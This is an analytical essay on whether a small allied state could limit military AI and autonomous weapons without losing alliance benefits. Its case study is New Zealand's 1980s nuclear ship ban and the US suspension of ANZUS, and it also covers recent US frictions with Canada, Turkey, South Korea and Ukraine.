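# Can a small allied state restrict military AI without losing access to its alliance?

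## What does a small state get from an alliance, and what might it want to restrict?

In a military alliance, each state undertakes to help the others, or at least to consider helping, if someone threatens them with force. Rolfe (1997) used this definition in *New Zealand's Security* to survey the eight or so alliances New Zealand had joined since 1945, and noted that scholars disagree about much of it, including whether an alliance needs a treaty. Most alliances that small democracies join are asymmetric, meaning that one member is far stronger than the rest and supplies most of the protection. The United States is the stronger member in NATO, which links North America and Europe, and in ANZUS, the 1951 treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

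Some smaller members also want limits on weapons that use artificial intelligence, while their protectors are building them. In New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the minute of a committee decision, ministers noted that unregulated autonomous weapons posed serious legal, ethical and security risks, and that New Zealand's close military partners were actively pursuing such weapons.

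### The parts of alliance access

A small state gets several things from an alliance. The best known is the security guarantee, a treaty promise to help an ally that is attacked. The others matter more day to day: intelligence, joint exercises, training places, equipment and spare parts, seats on planning bodies, and connections to shared networks. The stronger ally can withdraw any of these and leave the others in place.

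This has happened to Canada in stages. On 18 May 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, paused American participation in the Permanent Joint Board on Defense, an advisory body that the two countries had set up in 1940. He complained of slow progress on Canada's defence commitments and, according to CSIS's *The Politics and Repercussions of Washington’s Permanent Joint Board on Defense Pause*, of Canadian rhetoric. In November Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a classified memo that, by one senator's account, mostly limits informal contact such as conferences. His spokesman said that intelligence sharing would continue unchanged, as would work in NATO and in NORAD, the joint command that guards North American airspace, according to Newsday's *In secret memo, Hegseth restricts U.S.-Canada defense relationship* (2026). Percival (2026), in *Canada Defends Military Spending*, describes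 a Pentagon email of 3 December announcing that some regional commands would drop Canada from exercises they host, again with NATO and NORAD exempt.

The official boundaries may not fully match practice. In the Newsday story, an official from one of the Five Eyes countries (the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that American officials had shared less over the past year, with no formal change of policy.

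Turkey lost both equipment and training places when the United States removed it from the F-35 fighter programme in 2019, after it bought S-400 air defence systems from Russia. Turkish pilots and technicians training in America had to leave within weeks, The Defense Post reported, and the Pentagon began moving production of around 900 Turkish-made parts to other suppliers. Turkey stayed in NATO throughout. *Turkey's F-35 Comeback Bid Still Hinges On Getting Rid Of Russian S-400s* (Newdick, 2026) quotes a State Department spokesman who called Turkey "a valued NATO ally" while confirming that American law still bars it from buying the jet as long as it keeps the Russian systems.

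The United States used only military exercises to put pressure on South Korea. In August 2026 President Trump ordered US forces to shrink Ulchi Freedom Shield, an 11-day annual drill, citing Seoul's refusal to join his war against Iran as one reason, according to ABC News' *Trump's slight of South Korea in favor of North* (2026).

Access to intelligence and networks can end even faster, as Ukraine, a US partner but not a treaty ally, found in October 2026. Xinhua's *美媒：美国威胁停止与乌克兰共享情报* (2026), relaying a Washington Post story based on one unnamed source, reported that American intelligence officials had threatened to stop all sharing immediately if Ukraine kept striking Russian energy sites. Livingstone's *Ukrainian officials blame Pentagon for withholding life-saving intel from Kyiv* (2026) reported that Ukrainian officials soon said some kinds of intelligence appeared to have stopped. Trump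 had said the day before that sharing continued. That same week, the Starlink satellite terminals that Ukrainian units rely on slowed down without warning, interrupting several missions. An employee of Ukraine's defence ministry could not say whether a policy change was the cause. Elon Musk, whose company runs Starlink, replied that the American government owns the military version and that the American military decides on any limits.

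The guarantee is the hardest benefit to value, because it takes effect only in a war. The United States suspended its guarantee to New Zealand in the 1980s after a dispute over visits by nuclear-capable warships. Even a guarantee that is still in force can provide little assurance. Rolfe recalls that American officials gave Australia and New Zealand oral assurances of military support in 1963, when Indonesia was confronting the new state of Malaysia, but that Washington declined to extend any commitment when pressed. He attributes this mainly to Washington's lack of interest in the matter. He also argues that allies have to listen to each other, a benefit that no treaty lists. After the suspension, New Zealand kept quiet about the American invasion of Panama, while Canada, still an ally, criticised it sharply. Rolfe offers this only as soft evidence, and it covers one country's behaviour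 on a couple of occasions, but it suggests why governments value having a say with their allies.

In the disputes of 2019 and 2026, Washington objected to Canadian spending, a Canadian review of fighter purchases, a Russian missile system, South Korea's refusal to join a war and Ukraine's choice of targets. The cases show that a state can lose some benefits of an alliance and keep others. None of them concerned a ban on a weapon, so they don't show which benefits a ban on military AI would put at risk.

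Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces to share data, follow common procedures and fight together. It covers everything from ammunition that fits an ally's rifle to software that can read an ally's radar picture. New Zealand's 2018 defence policy requires its forces to be able to "operate effectively" with key security partners and with Australia, as The Strategist notes. Interoperability differs somewhat from the benefits listed above because an ally can't simply provide it. Both sides have to maintain it through compatible purchases and constant practice. It can also exist without routine joint planning. Rolfe found that Australia and New Zealand put great emphasis on compatible equipment and exercised together regularly, yet did no routine joint planning for the defence of Australia. A small state can therefore lose interoperability just by declining to buy what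 its ally has bought, even if nobody punishes it. This matters for AI because armed forces are building it into the networks that carry their shared data.

### From decision support to autonomous weapons

"Military AI" covers a wide range of software, and the kinds that worry governments fall along a spectrum. At one end is AI decision support, which combines data, finds or ranks targets, or suggests actions while a person decides. A navigation app works this way when it suggests a route that the driver can ignore. A military version might scan hours of drone video and mark likely trucks on a map, leaving an officer to choose what to do about them.

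Autonomous weapon systems go further. The New Zealand Cabinet described them in the usual way, as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Automatic emergency braking in a car is similar, because it acts before the driver does. Navies have long had ship's guns that, once a sailor switches them to automatic, detect and shoot at incoming missiles by themselves.

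That gun shows why few governments propose to ban everything that fits the definition. The New Zealand ministers placed autonomous weapons on a spectrum, from existing systems they considered acceptable to future ones operating wholly outside human control, and noted that the risks generally grow with autonomy. They also acknowledged military benefits. So they chose to seek a ban only on weapons too unpredictable or uncontrollable to meet legal or ethical requirements, and controls on the rest to ensure enough human oversight.

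Under these definitions, some decision-support software comes close to being an autonomous weapon. Suppose the officer with the map has forty suggested targets and ten seconds for each. The software counts as decision support because a person still decides, though the decision may be little more than a click. A rule that covers only autonomous weapons would not apply to that system, and extending it to do so would affect the routine work of allied headquarters.

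### Four kinds of restriction

A state that wants limits can place them in different spots, and the choice largely settles whom it inconveniences.

An *own-force restriction* limits what the state's own military may buy or use. For example, a parliament might forbid its army to acquire drones that pick their own targets.

A *territorial restriction* limits what allies may bring into the country or base there. The best-known example is New Zealand's law against visits by nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered ships.

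An *assistance restriction* limits the help a state may give an ally to do things the state has forbidden itself to do. It might bar intelligence officers from giving an ally coordinates that the ally will feed to an autonomous weapon.

*Treaty advocacy* means campaigning for international rules that would also bind allies. For example, New Zealand's ministers agreed in 2021 to press for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons.

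A government can adopt one of these kinds of restriction without the others. For instance, the decisions in the 2021 minute all concern New Zealand's position in international talks, and none limits what its own forces may buy. The kinds can also overlap. An own-force ban becomes something like an assistance restriction once the state's soldiers serve in a joint headquarters where an ally's software does the targeting.

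### What alliance theory predicts

Two ideas from the academic study of alliances help explain what a state risks by refusing an ally. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) describes two fears that affect how firmly every ally stands by its partners. One is abandonment, in which a partner reneges on its obligation. The other is entrapment, in which a partner drags the state into a war over interests it does not share, or shares only in part. Firm support gives a partner reason to stay loyal but may also make it bolder, which raises the risk of entrapment. Holding back lowers that risk but makes the partner more likely to hold back in turn. South Korea's refusal to fight Iran, followed by smaller exercises at home, fits this pattern closely.

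On this account, a small ally that refuses a weapon lowers its risk of entrapment but raises its risk of abandonment. If it keeps nuclear-armed ships out of its harbours, it is less likely to become a target in a war between other powers. If it keeps its staff out of an ally's autonomous operations, it is less likely to share the blame for an attack that no person chose.

How much an ally risks by refusing its protector depends on how much each needs the other. Snyder distinguished direct from indirect dependence. NATO's European members depended directly on American protection. The United States did not need them for its own defence, but it depended on them indirectly because it had a strategic interest in containing Soviet power. An ally in that position can refuse a good deal, because its protector would defend it anyway. Snyder thought that quarrels inside NATO went on for so long largely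 because the alliance security dilemma was weak. He expected allies to feel the dilemma more sharply in a world of several great powers than in one of two. A small state on territory that no great power is contesting has less room to refuse in either kind of world.

Snyder also observed that a stronger ally can restrain its partner by threatening to withhold support, and that a vague commitment gives more bargaining power over an ally than a firm one. The American warning to Ukraine about strikes on energy sites was restraint of this kind, though the support at stake was intelligence rather than troops.

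The theory has limits. Snyder deliberately excluded domestic politics and treated states as rational actors, whereas Rolfe traces the end of ANZUS in its old form to a change in New Zealand's domestic politics. The evidence on entrapment is also lopsided. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have not identified a war in which an ally emboldened by an American commitment trapped the United States, although concern for reputation or for allies' interests helped draw it into Korea, Vietnam and Libya. That finding concerns the strong partner's fear of entrapment and is weak evidence about the weaker partner's. The weaker partner also has options other than refusal. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) argue that junior allies in a crisis manage both risks at once by coordinating with the stronger partner while also bringing in outside help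 and offering the adversary inducements to talk. They argue that this can look like disloyalty even though its purpose is to preserve the alliance.

James Morrow's 1991 article, as described in Miyaoka's *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model*, explains alliances as trades rather than responses to fear. Morrow called an alliance asymmetric when "one ally gains security and the other autonomy". Security here means the ability to preserve the arrangements a state already likes, and autonomy means the freedom to pursue changes it wants. The weak state receives protection, and in return the strong state gets things that widen its freedom of action, such as military bases or a say in the weak state's policies. Morrow tested the model on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965. He argued that asymmetric alliances should last longer because the weak state gives up autonomy in exchange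 for protection, so changes in its military strength hardly affect the trade.

Applied to weapons, Morrow's model gives a more specific forecast than Snyder's because it implies that the strong ally will respond differently to different restrictions. A territorial restriction takes back exactly what the strong ally was receiving, so the strong ally should cut the security it supplies. An own-force restriction changes only the weak state's capabilities, which the strong ally was not seeking from the exchange, so it should have little effect on that security. Assistance restrictions and treaty advocacy fall in between. Assistance restrictions withdraw help on which the strong ally may rely. Treaty advocacy tries to narrow the strong ally's freedom everywhere, but it takes nothing away until a treaty exists and is binding. These predictions extend Morrow's reasoning and are not among his findings,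 since his own test concerned how alliances form and how long they last.

New Zealand's dispute fits the autonomy half of the model. Amy Catalinac interviewed 22 people involved, analysed parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984, and concluded that a desire for greater autonomy in foreign policy drove the refusal. Part of her study is preserved in Pearls and Irritations' *How and why New Zealand withdrew or was forced from ANZUS*.

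The forecast that limits on a state's own forces would do little harm to its alliance is less certain. Miyaoka objects that the United States has since 1948 expected its junior allies to contribute security as well as autonomy, under a Senate resolution that calls for "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". Japan has contributed both. It raised its military spending over six decades and widened the scope of its cooperation, while the area of American bases on its soil barely changed between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s. One country's history cannot overturn a statistical model, but the objection bears directly on military AI. If the stronger ally now relies on its partners' forces as well as their harbours and airfields, then a small state that keeps certain software out of its own army is also withholding part of its expected contribution.

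## Why did the United States suspend its alliance with New Zealand?

New Zealanders elected a Labour government on 14 July 1984, mostly because they were unhappy with the economy. Labour had long wanted to keep nuclear weapons and nuclear-propelled vessels out of the country because it thought they made New Zealand a potential Soviet target, as Young explained in *New Zealand Defence Policy Under Labour* (1986). It also wanted to renegotiate ANZUS to remove the treaty's nuclear element. David Lange, the new prime minister, confirmed the port ban almost at once but maintained that it did not reduce New Zealand's commitment to the alliance.

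He had some reason to think so. An earlier Labour government, under Norman Kirk, had kept nuclear ships out from 1972 to 1974. The United States sent no nuclear-powered vessels in those years, and the alliance continued. Robert Muldoon, the prime minister Lange defeated, had told voters they must choose between the ban and ANZUS. Labour responded by citing the Kirk years, according to the CIA's *New Zealand* (1985), an intelligence assessment of the new government.

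### The search for an acceptable ship

George Shultz, the American secretary of state, was in the region for the annual ANZUS meeting and saw Lange in Wellington on 17 July. The two governments never agreed on what Lange had told him. Richard Teare, then the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy, recalled in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' memories, that the Americans believed Lange would look for a way to keep nuclear-capable ships coming. The question stayed unresolved for five months. Teare also recalled that the visits did not matter to the US Navy, which burned extra fuel to make them. Washington wanted to preserve the principle that any of its ships could call on a treaty ally.

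In September Mike Moore, a close adviser to Lange, suggested to an American embassy official that the United States ask to send a conventionally powered ship and "tell David privately" that it carried no nuclear weapons. In December Lange announced that his government would assess for itself what weapons were on any ship proposed for a visit.

Washington first requested blanket approval for port calls throughout 1985. New Zealand asked it to request a specific visit instead, and the State Department then proposed sending one ship around the time of an ANZUS naval exercise in March. These details come from a Reuters report of 22 January 1985 in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* files on the dispute. The ship was the USS Buchanan, an old, conventionally powered destroyer that could carry nuclear weapons.

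NZHistory, the New Zealand government's history site, describes the request as a test of the new government's resolve. But Jon Glassman, who ran the State Department's Australia and New Zealand desk from 1985, remembered it as the first step of a compromise worked out with New Zealand's ambassador, Bill Rowling. Ships that plainly carried no nuclear weapons would visit first, and access would then widen. By his account, New Zealand seemed ready to accept until Lange ran into trouble with Labour's members of parliament. New Zealand refused the Buchanan's visit on 4 February 1985.

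### Neither confirm nor deny

Lange later wrote that the Buchanan "was almost certainly not armed" with nuclear weapons, but that "near-certainty was not now enough for us". *The ANZUS Rift* (Short, 1999), a study by a New Zealand air force officer at the American Air War College, quotes the passage.

The refusal resulted from a conflict between two policies. New Zealand would admit a warship only if it could be sure that the ship carried no nuclear weapons. American officials, under a policy known as "neither confirm nor deny," would not say whether any given ship or aircraft carried them. Telling the truth about the Buchanan might have harmed nobody, but it would have undone the policy for the rest of the fleet, because if officials had said that one ship carried no nuclear weapons, people would have assumed that the next ship they refused to discuss did. New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed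 ships therefore kept out every American warship, including those without nuclear weapons.

Washington gave military reasons for refusing to say which ships carried nuclear weapons. James Morton, the embassy's political counsellor, said that a ship took a long time to rearm, so the Soviet Union would gain an advantage from knowing that a particular ship had no nuclear weapons aboard. But CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand* points out that the published specifications of American vessels made it fairly simple to work out which ones carried them. According to the paper, the policy's more important use was to protect allied governments whose voters disliked nuclear weapons, and which preferred not to be able to confirm what was in their harbours.

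Japan depended on this arrangement more than any other country. Its official principles forbade it to make or possess nuclear weapons or let them in, yet much of the US Seventh Fleet was based in Japanese ports. The two countries' security treaty required Washington to consult Tokyo before introducing nuclear weapons. Because Washington had never consulted it, Tokyo assumed that no weapons had arrived. The CIA's *Growth and Manipulation of Antinuclear Sentiment in East Asia* (1986) describes this reasoning and the political uproar in 1981, when a former American ambassador said in an interview that nuclear-armed ships had been passing through Japanese ports for decades. Denmark and Iceland, both NATO members, also refused to have nuclear weapons on their territory but let American ships in without asking whether they carried any. Denmark would later have its own dispute over port visits.

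New Zealand's ban was much like theirs in substance, but its government insisted on an answer about ships' nuclear status. When Lange drafted a law in late 1985, *U.S. May End Treaty, New Zealand Is Warned* (Omang, 1985) reported one American official's view that Washington would accept a law allowing the prime minister to bar ships, as long as its criteria did not label every vessel by nuclear status. By that standard, Lange's plan to make his own assessment was no better than demanding an American assurance, because each approval or refusal would have publicly labeled the ship.

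### From cancelled exercises to a suspended treaty

The United States withdrew in stages over about eighteen months. It first pulled out of the March exercise, Sea Eagle, which Australia, the host, then cancelled, planning a bilateral exercise with the Americans instead. On 14 February 1985 officials in Washington went through a list of 47 exercises, meetings, visits and exchange posts, now in the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* papers. They cancelled some, redesigned others to leave New Zealand out and let the exchange posts lapse as people finished their tours. The White House's *United States Policy toward the New Zealand Government* (1985), dated 25 February, curtailed military relations until New Zealand changed its mind but ruled out economic sanctions.

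In a Washington Post interview published in March 1985, Rowling said his government had offered to do more non-nuclear military work in the Pacific to compensate for the ban (Oberdorfer, *New Zealand Envoy Urges Nonnuclear Ties*, 1985). The US measures stayed in place.

In October 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 193, *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (National Security Council, 1985). The directive kept the cuts in military and intelligence cooperation. It also ended New Zealand's "special relationship" as a very close ally in arms sales and export licences, and moved the country into the same group as other friendly countries. Reagan left the security guarantee in place but under review, and asked officials for further proposals if New Zealand wrote a more damaging ban into law. A month later Paul Wolfowitz, the State Department's senior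 official for East Asia, said publicly that such a law would probably end the American commitment.

At his final meeting with Shultz, in Manila in June 1986, Lange refused to lift the ban. "We part company as friends, but we part company," Shultz told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*. American officials could think of no other friendly country from which Washington had withdrawn a promise of defence. Lange said he could not believe that the United States would stand aside if New Zealand came under attack. An American official replied that it was just as hard to imagine New Zealand closing its ports.

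On 11 August 1986 Shultz informed New Zealand by letter that the United States was suspending its security obligations to it. The ANZUS treaty has no clause that allows a member to do this. Short argues that Australia and New Zealand accepted the letter because otherwise the United States would have left the ANZUS Council altogether. The suspension kept the treaty in force between the United States and Australia, and left New Zealand able to return.

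In June 1987, Parliament passed the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament and Arms Control Act, which allows the prime minister to admit only craft that are neither nuclear-powered nor carrying nuclear weapons. NSDD 193 had kept suspension of the US security guarantee in reserve to deter such a law, but Shultz suspended the guarantee ten months before the law passed.

### Why Washington punished a country it barely needed

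In a memo to Reagan of 21 February 1985, from another folder of the Reagan Library's *ANZUS* papers, Shultz wrote that his measures were unlikely in themselves to change the New Zealand government's position. He expected them to make a port ban less attractive to copy in places that mattered more to the United States, and to strengthen governments, such as Australia's, that faced anti-nuclear movements of their own.

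Nearly every American account describes a fear that other allies would follow New Zealand if Washington let its exception pass. Morton heard Pentagon officials speak of "the New Zealand disease", which they thought could infect Norway or Denmark. "No one gave a damn about New Zealand," he recalled. Glassman said that the sanctions had to be explicit to teach Europe and Japan a lesson. At Manila, Shultz said, "I'd hate to see the New Zealand policy spread." Outside government, the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to New Zealand's Challenge to Western Security in the South Pacific* argued that Washington had to show the policy would not work in New Zealand to prevent imitations elsewhere.

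The fear had some basis. In February 1985, within days of the Buchanan's refusal, a Japanese Socialist spokesman asked in parliament whether Japan could question Washington about visiting ships or use its own data to judge them. The government replied that the treaty rested on trust. In a paper of August 1986, the CIA nonetheless saw little chance that Japan would change course. It considered Australia the serious risk. The agency thought Australian Labor's leaders could maintain the existing policy for a year or two, but that a party controlled by its left wing might restrict ship visits and close the joint facilities, which the agency regarded as strategically important. A survey in December 1985 found that 53 per cent of Australians accepted visits by nuclear-powered American warships, down from 55 per cent in an earlier poll.

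It is harder to say whether the punishment stopped other countries from following New Zealand. Kim Beazley, a former Australian defence minister, thought it did. He recalled that the Americans were worried about Australia and above all Japan, and that cutting military ties with New Zealand was enough to warn both, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear-free New Zealand after Panetta comes calling* (2012). No large ally copied the ban. But the CIA wrote its forecasts after eighteen months of sanctions, so they can't show what would have happened without the sanctions, and it attributed Japan's steadiness to the Soviet military build-up nearby. China began demanding that visiting warships be free of nuclear weapons and turned French ships away from Qingdao in January 1986, though its officials denied that New Zealand had influenced them.

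Australia's role is unclear. Glassman remembered Canberra pushing very hard for action because the Australian Labor Party feared New Zealand's stance would spread within its own ranks. *Friendly Fire*, a history of the dispute by an official who travelled with Lange, reports that Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, privately despised Lange but urged Shultz to avoid retaliation and keep New Zealand informed. Hawke took that view in 1984, before the refusal, and Glassman was describing later talks, so Australia's position may have hardened. Several NATO and South-East Asian countries told Australia that Washington had over-reacted and risked creating a siege mentality in New Zealand, according to Australian papers reported by the New Zealand Herald.

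Morrow's model of alliances as trades does not explain this well, because New Zealand withdrew only a few port visits that the US Navy hardly wanted, yet lost the US security guarantee. Washington based its response on how much the same refusal would have hurt it in Yokosuka or Sydney.

### The American case

The United States wanted to make an example of New Zealand, but it also objected to the unequal sharing of risk. Teare explained that the United States had an obligation to defend New Zealand and might need everything in its arsenal to do so. Soon after the refusal, Congressman Guy Molinari argued in the House that a country that accepts such a promise but refuses to host the forces behind it asks others to carry the risk, as Cronic recounts in *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*. Shultz extended the argument to the other allies in a speech in Honolulu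 in July 1985, warning that if some members gave up unpopular duties, others would wonder why they should keep theirs, according to the New York Times' *Shultz, in Honolulu, Denounces New Zealand* (1985).

The most persuasive explanation is that giving New Zealand the same guarantee on easier terms would have undercut the Australian and Japanese governments at home. Hawke had fought the left wing of his own party to keep Australian ports open to American warships, and Japanese governments had faced repeated scandals over their silence about nuclear weapons on those ships.

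Washington also showed some restraint. Shultz told Reagan that petulance would spoil the chances of a reversal, make Lange look like a victim, upset Australia and provoke a backlash in other countries. Congress did not adopt Senator William Cohen's resolution to remove a trade protection that New Zealand enjoyed.

The case for the suspension looked weaker after September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush announced that he would take nuclear weapons off American surface ships, which removed most of the original quarrel. But in April 1993 Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told a Senate committee that it would be wrong to restore relations with "only a fair weather ally". Short thought the phrase unreasonable, since New Zealanders had fought beside Americans in both world wars, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf. That record does not quite rebut Larson, who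 was complaining about an ally that cooperates only on its own conditions. In a speech in New Zealand a year later, Larson said that the United States had respected New Zealand's right to disagree but could not meet its terms and still keep faith with the allies that provided "places and bases" and shared the burden of nuclear deterrence. By then the United States cared much less about the weapons themselves than about the rule that allies may not set conditions.

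### Why New Zealand held out

Catalinac concluded by elimination that a desire for autonomy drove the refusal. She took four possible motives from the literature on alliances. New Zealand might have been free-riding on American protection, hedging against entrapment in an American war, quietly balancing against American power, or seeking more freedom in foreign policy. She compared interviews she conducted in 2005 with earlier parliamentary debates on four private members' bills. The reasons people gave two decades later closely matched what supporters had argued at the time, according to the extracts in Pearls and Irritations.

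Other evidence supports part of this. Rowling's offer to do more in the Pacific is hard to reconcile with free-riding, and Lange's constant assurances about ANZUS do not look like balancing against the United States. Entrapment is harder to dismiss, because Labour's stated reason for the ban was that the ships made New Zealand a target. The four motives also leave out moral opposition to nuclear weapons, and Lange made the moral case against them in a well-known debate at Oxford in 1985. The CIA could not find one Labour MP who favoured letting the weapons in.

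Public opinion only partly explains the government's ban on nuclear ships. According to *Friendly Fire*, around three-quarters of those polled supported ANZUS, and about as many opposed nuclear weapons in New Zealand's harbours. These positions were incompatible, so the two majorities did not show the government which one to give up. Catalinac found that more people wanted to stay in ANZUS than wanted to ban the ships, and that only a bare majority agreed with the government's policy when the dispute broke out. She concluded that neither the public nor a committed minority had forced Lange to adopt it.

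The Labour Party's record is hard to reconcile with the second half of that conclusion. In 1983 Lange suggested that nuclear-powered ships were safe and might be allowed in, and Labour's members of parliament overwhelmingly voted him down. His deputy, Geoffrey Palmer, told the American embassy in 1984 that Labour needed the anti-nuclear plank to attract enough young people to round up votes. When Lange defended the policy to Hawke that August, Hawke remarked that Lange did not seem convinced by his own argument, and Lange agreed.

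Both governments then miscalculated, which turned a party commitment into a rupture. The CIA judged that Lange expected the Americans to accept a compromise on his terms, and that his off-the-cuff remarks to the press left him less and less room to make one. After he told reporters that no nuclear ship would enter under any circumstances, he could accept only a ship that was demonstrably non-nuclear. Senior foreign ministry officials in Wellington also thought that "some sort of compromise" was possible, according to Newshub's *CIA documents* (2017). On the American side, Morton recalled that his ambassador blocked any reporting that suggested a crisis was coming, and that Washington did not want to hear it anyway.

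Lange received several warnings. Hawke told him that ANZUS and ship visits could not be separated, and Britain delivered a memorandum with a similar message in September 1984. Glassman described a secret meeting in Los Angeles at which he and a colleague read the planned sanctions aloud. Lange replied that without the intelligence reports he would have more time for the comics in parliament. He once quoted the proverb "Take what you want, said God, and pay for it" while discussing the problem with his advisers.

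So miscalculation can explain why New Zealand first refused the Buchanan, but not why it kept refusing for the next two years, when the consequences were clear. Catalinac's explanation, the desire for autonomy, is stronger for that period, partly because Washington's punishment rallied people who had been lukewarm about the policy. The deputy prime minister remembered thinking, "you're not going to tell us what to do." The CIA's 1986 paper cites a long-standing embassy contact who said that many Labour members with no history of anti-Americanism now saw the United States as their opponent. The desire for autonomy was therefore both a cause of the dispute and a result of the punishment, and the two are hard to separate using interviews recorded twenty years later.

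New Zealanders also did not feel they were giving up much. In a March 1985 poll, 69 per cent believed that the United States would still help them if they were attacked. Catalinac, comparing New Zealand with Australia, suspected that allies want more autonomy when they feel less threatened. But the CIA reported that Australians did not see the Soviet Union as a direct military threat either, and Australia welcomed the Buchanan to its ports in March 1985. New Zealand's low sense of threat may have made its refusal possible, but the Australian case suggests that the refusal also required a party conference that could bind its leaders and a prime minister who had left himself no way to back down.

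## What did New Zealand lose, keep and later recover?

The American measures hit New Zealand's armed forces hardest. Sailors, pilots and staff officers lost most of their routine contact with American counterparts, in some cases until 2012, while trade between the two countries grew. Washington withdrew the benefits of the alliance one at a time and restored most of them the same way, over more than a quarter of a century, but it has never restored the security guarantee.

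| Benefit | What Washington cut, and when | What remained or took its place | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | The whole guarantee, August 1986 | Treaty obligations between New Zealand and Australia | Not restored |
| Exercises | All joint exercises, from early 1985 | Exercises with Australia, Britain, Malaysia and Singapore | Exceptions by 2005; large exercises from 2012 |
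| Use of US bases | Stops by New Zealand warships and military aircraft, except by waiver | Civilian ports | Case-by-case approval for ships, September 2012 |
| Staff courses and exchange posts | Both, in stages from 1985 | New Zealand's posts with five-nation military bodies | Courses in the 1990s; exchanges still closed in 1999 |
| High-level contact | Meetings above assistant secretary, from 1985 | Lower-level diplomacy | Gradually from 1990, formally in February 1994 |
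| Purchasing and spares | Close-ally terms, October 1985; logistics agreement, June 1987 | Sales on the terms for friendly non-allies | "Major non-NATO ally" status, 1996 |
| Intelligence | Much military intelligence and some signals intelligence, from February 1985 | The five-country signals network, Australian reports and a larger New Zealand agency | Fully in August 2009 |

### The military losses

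Short, the air force officer who studied the dispute at the American Air War College, had seen its effects in his own squadron. In the late 1970s and early 1980s he flew maritime patrol aircraft that exercised regularly with American forces, including at RIMPAC, a large naval exercise off Hawaii. He flew with six US Navy exchange officers and thought their experience was invaluable to such a small unit. When he returned as a flight commander in 1987, few exercises were left, and the squadron struggled to maintain even a reduced standard of readiness.

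The United States also refused to join any exercise to which another country had invited New Zealand, so a host that wanted the Americans had good reason to leave the New Zealanders out. New Zealand could still train with Australia and through the Five Power Defence Arrangements, which link both countries with Britain, Malaysia and Singapore. But Short quotes one correspondent of a New Zealand defence magazine who complained in 1998 that his country now usually took part as the junior partner, there to learn.

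New Zealand's military aircraft and ships could not stop at American installations, even in transit, but American transport planes kept using Christchurch to supply their country's bases in Antarctica. New Zealand's 1987 law had allowed for those flights. It lets the prime minister approve whole classes of foreign military aircraft in advance, and it specifically mentions Antarctic research flights.

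New Zealand regained access to staff courses earlier than to exercises. By 1999 New Zealanders commonly attended the senior staff courses of all four American services, and ten were studying in the United States when Short wrote. Exchange posts like those that had brought American airmen to his squadron remained closed.

The United States also severely limited diplomatic contact for a time. The White House barred State Department officials above the rank of assistant secretary from meeting New Zealand's diplomats, according to *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* (Fisher, 1989), a Heritage Foundation paper that supported the sanctions.

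Purchasing became slower and more expensive. President Reagan's directive of October 1985 had already ended New Zealand's close-ally terms. In February 1987 the American embassy announced that it would not renew a separate logistical support agreement, due to expire on 21 June. The Press's *U.S. cuts logistical support agreement* (1987) reported that New Zealand would likely pay more, might wait longer in the queue of buyers, and would find it harder to learn what American suppliers had to offer. The air force relied on American manufacturers for several of its main aircraft, so it would have to buy parts earlier and pay to store them. The only lost saving the newspaper cited was a slight discount on a $140 million refit of the Skyhawk jets' electronics. Frank O'Flynn, the defence minister, said that the decision would make little practical difference.

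The security guarantee had always been incomplete. Alexander (1998), a New Zealand Army major at the US Marine Corps staff college, pointed out in *Reassessing the Security Treaty Between Australia, New Zealand, and the United States* that ANZUS lacks NATO's wording that an attack on one member is an attack on all. Each party promises only to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so the US Congress could have refused to pay for a long operation. This makes New Zealand's loss smaller, though an attacker would still have had to take the American promise into account.

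New Zealand also kept the part of the ANZUS treaty that ties it to Australia. Ayson (2021), in *ANZUS at 70*, observed that New Zealand governments call Australia their only formal ally but prefer to describe the relationship through Closer Defence Relations, a 1991 arrangement that is not an alliance. ANZUS remains the obvious source of the alliance obligation. In May 2021 a reporter asked Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, whether he would expect New Zealand's support in a war with China over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Morrison replied that "ANZUS arrangements were clear". New Zealand thus gave up American protection but still risks being drawn into a war, because Australia might well follow the United States into one.

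### What happened to intelligence

The Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, intercepts foreign radio and satellite messages and exchanges the results with its four Five Eyes partners. Its work was so secret in 1985 that most New Zealanders could rely only on the press, which uniformly reported that the Americans had cut off all intelligence. Sir Ewan Jamieson, who headed the armed forces at the time, later wrote that the flow from the United States "was terminated".

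Hager (1996), in *Secret Power*, called this untrue. Drawing on anonymous interviews with more than fifty people in or near the intelligence world, he reported that the Americans had cut military intelligence considerably but that most other reports kept arriving. Staff in the GCSB's communications centre immediately noticed that incoming documents no longer carried the routing marks that show where a report came from and where it is going. Hager believed that someone in Washington wanted no paper proof that American reports were still reaching Wellington. The marks reappeared once the public argument had died down. Meanwhile, the GCSB's liaison officer kept his post at its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA), and an NSA officer on loan to Wellington continued to run the GCSB's policy and planning until 1987.

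The GCSB's own papers describe a more serious loss. *Signals Intelligence in New Zealand during the Cold War* (Filer, 2019) draws on a draft history by Colin Hanson, the bureau's first director. Hanson recalled "powerful voices in Washington" that wanted a complete break, and was grateful that Lincoln Faurer, the head of the NSA, had argued strongly against damaging the five-country arrangement. Filer concluded that the United States still significantly reduced New Zealand's access to signals intelligence. He cites a thesis by Alexandra Neems, whose sources said that the NSA had asked the other partners to leave American material out of what they gave New Zealand. The GCSB also lost its place at a regional conference of allied signals agencies.

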